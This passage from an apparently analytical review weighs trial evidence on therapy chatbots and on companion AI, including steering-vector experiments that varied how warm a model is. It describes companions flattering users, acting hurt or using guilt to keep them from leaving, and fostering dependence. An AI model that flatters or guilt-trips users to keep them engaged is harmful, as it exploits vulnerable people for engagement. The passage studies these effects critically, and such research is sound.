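Therabot was the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). A team at Dartmouth College had been developing it since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that the team used adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave Therabot to 106 of them and put the other 104 on a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four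 weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of eating disorders. These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include any recovery that would have happened without Therabot. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) gives large effect sizes in favour of Therabot over a waitlist, of about 0.85, 0.84 and 0.82 respectively. A 19% fall can have almost the same effect size as a 51% fall because the effect size also depends on the spread of scores and on how the waitlist group did.

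Therabot's advantage over the waitlist was statistically significant at four and eight weeks. But users could still use it at eight weeks, so the trial can't show what happens when people stop.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. The researchers didn't assign anyone to therapy with a human, so he was comparing their results with those of other trials, whose patients may have differed in many ways. Users also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist. That is encouraging if the bond helps people recover, but PAIR's users felt understood whether or not it had read them correctly.

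The trial tested Therabot with staff monitoring it. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, the first author, warned that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". A company that released a similar chatbot without such staff couldn't assume it would be as safe. Heinz and his co-authors also point out that nobody has trained or evaluated companion chatbots to treat clinical-level symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), so the trial's result doesn't extend to them.

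### A therapy app against ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues compared a specialised product directly with a general-purpose assistant. They randomly assigned 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, to one of three groups for three weeks:

- 44 people used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, in which the chatbot identifies a problem and helps the user find a small step towards solving it.
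- 60 people talked to ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4o) for at least ten minutes, three times a week, as if it were a therapy chatbot.
- 43 people only filled in the questionnaires.

Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (d = −0.47), and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (d = −0.44). Both differences were statistically significant, but smaller than the 3.3 points needed to matter clinically. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression scale that also covers how far symptoms disrupt daily life.

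The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. This is a problem for companies that sell therapy apps, because customers might reasonably ask why they should pay for one. Similarly, in the small study of people troubled by the fear of missing out, plain GPT-4o did about as well as a chatbot built for the purpose.

However, the trial was far too small to show that the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, so either could be usefully better. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2).

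Many participants also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 37% never completed the final survey, but its table of participants lists dropout as 52%. People who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promo code and followed a more rigid format. The researchers recruited some participants through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

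A specialised product might still be worth having if it is safer or more predictable. ChatMind, for instance, redirects users to helplines when it detects talk of suicide, while the researchers relied on OpenAI's built-in safeguards for the ChatGPT group. A therapy company can also keep using the version it tested, whereas OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o. But these advantages also need evidence, which a trial this size can't provide.

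Specialised products may also get people to practise more. In *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 45 university students learned mindfulness skills from a chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy, a general-purpose chatbot or a web page. Adherence was highest with the specialised chatbot (71%), followed by the web page (53%) and the general chatbot (42%). The language that students typed also became much more positive with the specialised chatbot than with the general one (d = 0.99). More positive language doesn't necessarily mean fewer symptoms, though, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the specialised chatbot works as a treatment.

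### More use, the same relief

The most informative trial with an active control came from Limbic, the London company in the FDA's pilot programme. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave Limbic's app to 322 American adults and a digital workbook to 218. All of them had raised scores for anxiety or depression, and none was seeing a therapist. The app and the workbook taught the same course of CBT, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The app taught it through conversation, and the workbook was a PDF with text, pictures and boxes to fill in.

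Over six weeks, people given the app opened it 9.6 times on average and spent a total of 61 minutes in it. Those given the workbook opened it 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes in it, although a tenth of them also printed it out. Yet depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, but the workbook group had started with slightly higher scores, and the rates of improvement didn't differ significantly.

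This trial found no difference in depression, and it was large enough that its confidence interval makes an advantage of more than about one PHQ-9 point over six weeks unlikely for either product. Kuta and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't exclude a difference of more than two points between their chatbots.

Limbic staff wrote the paper, and the company built both the app and the workbook. This makes the result more convincing, because the company had predicted that its app would reduce symptoms more and could have favored it by designing a weak workbook. Its staff are more likely to have overstated the app's other benefits. For example, they reported that people who chose its guided sessions improved more in daily functioning than active workbook users, but those people may have been more motivated to begin with.

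The trial had no waitlist group, so it is unclear whether either product reduced symptoms. The researchers selected people with high symptom scores, which tend to fall without treatment. McFadyen and colleagues reply that symptoms fell further than they usually do in other trials' waitlist groups, and that people who spent longer with either product improved faster. The first point suggests the products may have helped, but motivation could again explain the second.

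People may also have used the app too little to benefit from its distinctive features. They spent about an hour in it over six weeks, while Therabot's users averaged more than six hours over four weeks. Therabot's users had more serious problems and got daily prompts, so a fair test would give a similar group the same prompts and a good workbook.

Companies are often involved in this research. For example, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the wellbeing app Flourish at several institutions. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and another holds shares in it. Independent trials with good active controls would be more useful than another developer-run trial with a waitlist control.

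### What happens when researchers pool the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, which helps when each is small. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines ten trials with 1,301 adults. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) focuses on adolescents and young adults. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people. The analysis most relevant to current chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 20 trials of generative AI. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results.

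| Analysis | What it combined | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 trials of CBT chatbots, 2 of them generative | −0.40 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Feng and colleagues | 26 trials of chatbots, mostly not generative, in young people | −0.43 | −0.37 |
| Analysis in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 18 trials of AI chatbots | −0.26 | −0.19 |
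| Analysis described by Yesil | 20 trials of generative AI | −0.21 (not significant in a stricter test) | −0.14 (not significant) |

In all the analyses, chatbots reduce depression somewhat, but the analyses are not independent, because some of the same trials appear in more than one. Given the spread of scores in Kuta and colleagues' trial, an effect of −0.21 is about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9, and −0.40 is about 2.3. Both are less than 3.3, but a small average can include a minority who improve a lot. A small average benefit from something cheap could also be worthwhile if it reached millions of people who would otherwise get nothing.

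The results also vary a good deal between trials. Yuan and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. It runs from −1.09 to 0.30, so a new CBT chatbot might help a great deal, do nothing or make people slightly worse. They rated the certainty of their evidence as low and found signs that researchers may have left disappointing trials unpublished.

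#### Why anxiety may be harder

Yuan and colleagues suggest that chatbots did little for anxiety partly because only one of the ten trials included exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Exposure is a standard part of treating many anxiety disorders, and it works by making people uncomfortable for a while. A chatbot that aims to leave its user calmer after each conversation could therefore hinder her recovery. Someone terrified of phone calls may feel much better if the chatbot helps her write an email instead, but she will still be as afraid of making calls.

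Judging how much fear a person can take also requires reading her state accurately, and PAIR's estimates were weakest for arousal. This explanation is still tentative, because the other analyses found larger effects on anxiety, and Feng and colleagues found an effect on anxiety almost as large as the one they found on depression.

#### Which comparison, and which chatbots?

In the review by Yuan and colleagues, chatbots had their largest effect on depression in trials that compared them with books (−0.53). The effect was smaller against waitlists (−0.19) and not significant against usual care (−0.09). The diary app example would suggest the opposite order. But these trials differed in much more than their control groups. In four of the five book trials, participants' average age was below 27, while the largest waitlist trial, with 487 adults in Malawi, found almost no effect. The control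 groups may also have ignored their books. Feng and colleagues likewise found the largest effects against information such as e-books, but no significant benefit against active controls, which they define to include usual treatment.

Most of this evidence concerns older technology. Eight of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' analysis tested chatbots that choose their replies from a prepared set. Feng and colleagues ended their search in January 2025, before the Therabot paper came out, and found only three trials of generative chatbots. The estimated effect of generative chatbots on depression was large but too uncertain to be statistically significant. Generative chatbots had the largest effect of any type on overall distress, so the depression result is probably due to the small number of trials rather than a failure of the technology.

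More trials have not produced a stronger result, however. In the 20 trials that Yesil describes, generative chatbots were more engaging and seemed more empathetic than rule-based ones, but the benefits for depression were small. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Negative feelings declined moderately, but positive feelings didn't increase significantly. Feng and colleagues found much the same.

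*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a longer trial, in which giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a full year. About one in eight women has symptoms of depression in the perinatal period, according to *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026), so many health services would like to help this group. The mothers were given access, which doesn't guarantee use, but a health service that offers a chatbot can only give access too.

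### Does anyone get worse?

Some people can get worse even when the average improves. To show whether this happened, researchers need to report how many people in each group got worse, but few report much about safety. Of the 14 studies that Im and Woo reviewed, 13 have no safety results in their summary.

Limbic's trial is one of the better ones in this respect. The researchers asked all participants each week about new physical or mental health problems. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one, and none met the criteria for a serious adverse event. Users rated only one of 1,222 conversations as harmful, and a therapist who reviewed it judged the AI's behaviour benign. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents.

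These results are reassuring for the people who took part, but the trials excluded many of those most likely to come to harm. Limbic turned away anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. ChatGPT and Replika don't screen their users this way.

Trials of this size also can't detect rare harms. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if none of 322 people suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 100. Among a million users, that would be about 9,000 people. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take much larger studies or monitoring after release.

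Research on harms outside trials doesn't fill the gap. A review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026 examined 119 papers and listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). The review describes the conceptual work on these harms as still speculative. It could not establish how often sycophancy, false information and bias occur or how they affect users.

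### Which of the four views the results help

The results give the most support to people who want treatments tested. Benefits vary so much between products and settings that a company advertising relief from depression should have to show that its own chatbot provides it. The results give less support to the case for professional oversight, because none of these trials compared the same chatbot with and without supervision. The closest evidence is an observational study of 244 NHS patients in group therapy. According to Im and Woo, the recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher among patients who used Limbic's app, but those patients may have been more motivated to begin with.

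Nothing in these trials supports laws that restrict therapy apps and leave people to use ChatGPT as a therapist instead. Kuta and colleagues found no sign that such laws either protect patients or leave them worse off.

Defenders of free choice can say that some support seems better than none, at least for mild depression over a few weeks. Limbic's trial also fits their comparison with self-help books. If a chatbot relieves symptoms about as well as a workbook, it seems odd to require a licence only for the chatbot. However, a chatbot can flatter its user or ask her to stay, which a workbook can't do, so its risks may differ even if its benefits are the same.

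These results are of little use to people who think the user should set the emotional goal, because the questionnaires measure everyone against the same goal. The man with the missing overtime could finish a trial calmer and with a lower GAD-7 score but still without his back pay, and the researchers would count him as a success.

The trials of Therabot, ChatMind and Limbic's app also give supporters of bans little evidence, because they enrolled only adults and tested products designed to treat or support them. They did not test companion chatbots that act hurt when a teenager says goodnight. Such a chatbot could lift her mood every evening while making it harder for her to leave.

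## Does better mood last, and does the person become dependent?

A chatbot could keep someone coming back after it has stopped making her feel better. Psychologists explain this by distinguishing liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it out or keep it going. The two normally rise and fall together. Someone who enjoys the coffee at a café goes back, and when the coffee gets worse she stops. In an addiction, wanting can stay strong after liking has faded, so that a smoker of thirty years gets little pleasure from a cigarette but will still go out in the rain to buy a packet.

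Researchers check whether wanting and enjoyment separate because heavy use alone shows very little. A person may talk to a chatbot for an hour a day because it does her good. If she wants it more while enjoying it less, something other than enjoyment is probably bringing her back. This sign isn't conclusive, because happy couples also lose some of their early excitement while growing more attached each year, but the benefits of their relationship justify the attachment. A person is dependent when she keeps feeling drawn to a system that no longer benefits her to a matching degree, or that crowds out other sources of support. To detect dependence, researchers have to measure how much people want to use the system, how much they enjoy it, whether it benefits them, and how much contact they have with other people.

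### Setting the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two trials with 3,534 UK adults. The trials varied how relationship-seeking an AI was, meaning how far it presented itself as a social partner. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, simulates feelings, claims to have lived through things, tells the user more and more about "itself" and acts as if it has a stake in the user's life.

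Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make models warm, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the behaviour of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer to push the model's behaviour in some direction. To find theirs, Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of test conversations with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and the other cold and formal. A training procedure then searched for a single vector *v* that made the relationship-seeking reply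 more likely when added and the formal reply more likely when subtracted. In the trials, they changed the activations *h* at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to

*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. They made five versions of the model, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at −1 it is at its coldest and at 1 it is at its warmest. In a calibration study, 297 people judged that the model became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

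As the model became warmer, its sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. People who got a warmer model therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and we can't tell from the trials which of the two affected them.

In the four-week trial, 2,028 people talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the single-session trial, 1,506 others talked to theirs once and, about a month later, answered more questions. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, the topic (people's own emotional lives or UK policy), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Differences between doses or topics can therefore show causation, but differences between the two trials can't, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other.

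### Enjoyment fell while the pull grew

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose by about the same amount. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions of the AI. It also rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the AI, especially if it was warm.

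The warm versions also left people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. This complicates the view that users should set the emotional goal. The earlier paper on socioaffective alignment warned that a companion might shape the goals it is supposed to serve, but had little evidence for this. This trial provides some, because people were randomly assigned to versions and the warm ones increased their desire for AI companionship.

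People felt better straight after talking. Among those who discussed emotional topics, the warm versions lifted mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, though this advantage shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues also combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing into a score for emotional health. After four weeks, the difference in this score between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm from warmth. The researchers also found no effect on loneliness or social connection.

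Everyone in the four-week trial talked to an AI, so the result doesn't show that doing so has no effect. People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people in the single-session trial, the emotional group did about the same and the policy group did slightly better. If that comparison is fair, discussing feelings didn't harm people, but it also didn't bring the slight benefit that discussing policy did.

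#### How strong a sign is this?

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings of liking and wanting the AI changed. The two moved in the same direction for 63% of participants. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern that suggests dependence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person will show this pattern. If the warm version also discusses emotions while the cold one discusses policy, the estimate rises to one in 11.

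The 23% figure probably overestimates how many people were becoming dependent. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, so some may have been sorry that it was ending. But the study ended for everyone, so this can't explain why distress was higher with the warm versions. The 6-point difference is therefore better evidence of dependence than the 23%.

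The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants either leave at the end or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, and warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. The behavioural evidence that warmth draws people to the AI is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

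### Why a moderate dose attracted most

The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) scored higher than every other version, including the warmest, for engagement, attachment, seeming like a friend and making people want AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. Someone who mentions she is moving house may be pleased if a chatbot says that moving is exhausting. If it says it cried when it moved out of its own flat, she may remember that it has never had a flat. The calibration study makes it unlikely that people disliked the warmest version because it wrote badly. But the trials didn't test the uncanny valley explanation directly, and irritation at so much flattery would produce the same curve.

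The curve matters because companies tune their models to what users prefer. A company doing this would tend to avoid the extreme and settle near the dose that creates the most attachment, even if nobody there had thought about attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28. However, an AI grader assigned these scores from single replies. Llama-3.1-70B is also well behind today's assistants, and people might accept a higher dose from a more convincing model.

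Rules that ban only the most blatant displays, such as claims to be human, could miss the milder warmth that people find most attractive. Limits on memory may also do less than their supporters hope. Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but memory had no effect on how likeable or engaging they found it, and little or no effect on most other measures.

### Relief from loneliness, one session at a time

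Other experiments used chatbots closer to commercial companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked to either the chatbot or a stranger. It didn't change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. Each group was small, with 37 to 58 people.

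In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to the chatbot daily for a week, and another 362 only reported how lonely they were. Chatbot users' loneliness fell on average from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. But it didn't fall any faster from day to day than it did among people who never talked to the chatbot, so the relief seems to have worn off by the next day.

The effect depended heavily on the chatbot's manner. In another of their experiments, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant built on the same model reduced it by 2.1. Feeling heard explained most of the difference. Warmth therefore relieves loneliness, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial it also made people want to keep using the chatbot, so a company may find it hard to remove that desire without losing the relief.

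Relief after each session could still add up over time, but two trials that measured loneliness separately from the conversations suggest that it doesn't. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

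Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy wasn't the problem. The researchers suggest that people also need to give support, and the students were more likely to return it when their partner was a person. A companion that acts as if it needs its user might provide some of the feeling of giving support, but acting this way also lets some companions use guilt to keep users from leaving as soon as they want to.

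In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas objects to this comparison because the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and it isn't clear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The UBC researchers add that students have many potential friends nearby, so a chatbot might do more for a housebound 80-year-old.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

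In a survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing after the study ended, though some had stopped within days. Only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. This is good evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion gets hooked. It is weaker evidence about people who choose companions, because these participants were paid to use Replika and many may never have wanted one. Continued use also doesn't by itself show dependence, since people can play a word game regularly without being distressed when they stop.

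### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

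People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. This result attracts the most attention, but it can't show that the extra time caused the harm, because the amount of time people spent was not randomly assigned. People who were having a bad month may have talked more.

Even the comparisons between assigned groups are less reliable than they look. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the voice made people talk longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four, so someone who spent five minutes a day was a heavy user for the text group but a light one for the expressive-voice group. Comparing these people loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Another abstract of the trial, for *How AI and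 Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it to compare against, and the season could explain both changes. Dependence was low to begin with, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

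*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from the same trial. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. People who could discuss anything shifted in the same direction, and those who discussed impersonal topics barely changed. Participants were assigned to these groups at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. However, these are stated preferences, and the trial did not check whether participants talked to their friends less.

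The people who discussed personal topics also scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who could discuss anything. Apparently, they could become more willing to confide in an AI without feeling that they needed it. A trial that measured only distress or craving would not detect this greater willingness.

Shi and colleagues argue that most people don't set out to find emotional support from AI. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is with a colleague, gets a kind reply and says more next time. Consistent with this, a third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. If Shi and colleagues are right, a law that covers only companion apps will miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

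### Does AI take the place of people?

In the most direct test, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and compared them with 319 who didn't have to. Loneliness fell significantly further among those who gave it up (β = −0.099, p = .028), and they interacted more with other people. They were also more satisfied with those interactions, though that difference just missed statistical significance.

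This shows that AI can displace human contact, but emotional support may not be the reason. The participants gave up AI for everything, including work, so someone who would normally ask ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap might have asked a neighbour instead. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable.

Studies that follow people for a year are closer to ordinary life, but they can't show causation. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more isolated, though a single question measured this. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only for the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk told 404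 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", but that other changes in people's lives could also make them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Chatbot use may have displaced time with people, but the study measured all three in the same survey, so losing touch with friends could equally have come first. Involvement at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing at the second.

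People with few friends may be more at risk than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that wellbeing was lower among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The access argument is strongest for these people, so it would matter a great deal if companions were making them worse. But the study shows only a correlation, and people with few friends may seek more support from AI when they are already doing badly.

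*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) examined use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. It followed up 114 adults a year after an experiment in which five weeks of emotional conversations had increased attachment to AI but not dependence. People who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether to escape, socialise, have fun or get things done, had more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did.

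That supports the idea of a drift from practical to emotional use, but less strongly than it seems. In the original questionnaire for problematic use, turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety is itself a symptom. If the version used here kept that item, some of the link with emotional use comes from how problematic use is defined. The researchers also measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't show that it grew during the year.

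| Study | People and length | Main result | Can it show causation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks; 1,506 for one session | Warm AI raised separation distress by 6 points and left emotional health unchanged | Yes, for warm against cold AI |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for 28 days | Longer daily use went with more dependence (β = 0.10) | Not for time spent; only partly for voice and topic |
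| Shi and colleagues | The same 981 | Preference for human support fell 10.3% after personal conversations | Yes, for the effect of topic on stated preference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for three weeks | No significant effect on loneliness; 22% went on using Replika after the study ended, 62% went on playing word games | Yes |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 for a week | Loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during a session | Yes, for relief straight afterwards |
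| UBC | 296 for two weeks | Only texting a person reduced loneliness | Yes |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 for two weeks | Giving up AI reduced loneliness (β = −0.099) | Yes, for all AI use together |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | Over 2,000 for a year | Isolation and chatbot use predicted each other, depending on the measure | No |
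| Zhang and colleagues | 439 after a year | More involvement went with less contact in person (β = −0.17) | No |
| Suh and colleagues | 114 after a year | Earlier motives predicted problematic use | No |

### Loneliness, love and the calendar

Lonely people seek out chatbots, which could explain much of what the year-long surveys found, but not the results of the randomised trials, where lonely people were about as likely to be assigned to one group as another. Those trials support the narrower conclusion that warm AI makes people feel better for a while and want more of it, without any lasting benefit that researchers have detected. None of them shows that companions make people lonelier than they would have been without AI, although the deactivation trial comes close.

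Defenders of companions can also reply that attachment isn't a harm. De Freitas's review argues that a companion can be a comfort in distress and a base from which to deal with other people. Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet, and people don't usually treat grief for a pet as evidence that the pet was harmful. Li Linlin's days of crying show that she was attached to her AI boyfriend, but not that he was bad for her.

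*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt considerably more cared for, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. De Freitas co-authored the six-week trial of the wellbeing app Flourish, in which students with the app felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students without it. These results suggest that AI doesn't inevitably displace human relationships, and that an app's design may determine whether its users turn towards other people or away from them.

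This defence works best where someone gets a lasting benefit from the attachment, as when a dog gets its owner out of the house every morning. Kirk and colleagues looked for a benefit over four weeks that might justify the extra attachment to warm AI, and didn't find one.

But four weeks is short, and the results of a longer trial could differ in either direction. The novelty may wear off, as it did for the 108 of Zhang and colleagues' 439 users who had stopped using Character.AI by the second survey. Dependence may also take longer to develop, since people rarely become dependent on gambling in a month of ten-minute sessions. And someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night may respond quite differently from a paid participant who has to be reminded to log in.

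### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would recruit people who want a companion, including many who are isolated, and follow them for at least a year. It would randomly assign each person to a moderately warm AI companion, a plain AI assistant, a human texting partner or a diary. Comparison with the plain assistant would show what warmth adds, and comparison with the diary would show whether AI adds anything.

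Researchers would need to measure loneliness on ordinary mornings, not just after a conversation, when almost any pleasant chat would seem to help. To measure dependence, they could ask a person how much they would have to pay her to give up the AI companion for a week, and record whether she had tried to cut down and failed. With her permission, they could also use phone records to check whether she called and met her friends less, which would be more reliable than asking her.

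The most informative part might be the end, when the researchers took the companion away for a month or two. If it had been helping, her loneliness should return to roughly its starting level. If she had become dependent, she might become lonelier than before she started using it, at least for a while. And if it had been taking the place of time with other people, she should start seeing more of them, as participants did when they gave up AI for two weeks.

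Such a study would have to be large because the average effects so far are small. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes roughly 1,600 people in each group. It would also be hard to justify giving isolated people a product for a year to see whether they become dependent on it. Researchers could instead pay a random selection of existing companion users to stop for two months. That would be cheaper and easier to defend, but researchers would learn more about the effects of stopping than about how dependence develops.

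## Can people give meaningful consent?

Someone might use a warm chatbot even though she knows it may leave her wanting more of it. Whether her choice makes the chatbot's influence acceptable depends on whether her consent is valid. Doctors and researchers usually treat consent as valid only if the person gets the relevant information (disclosure), understands it, is free to refuse (voluntariness), and is able to make the decision (capacity).

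Suppose a woman whose husband has just left her opens an assistant at two in the morning, and it offers to help her calm down. Disclosure would mean telling her that the assistant estimates her feelings, what emotional state it steers her toward, how it does so, and what the company gains if she comes back. The company may not know what that state is, since it is possible that no one chose it, but it could test how the assistant affects people's moods and publish the results.

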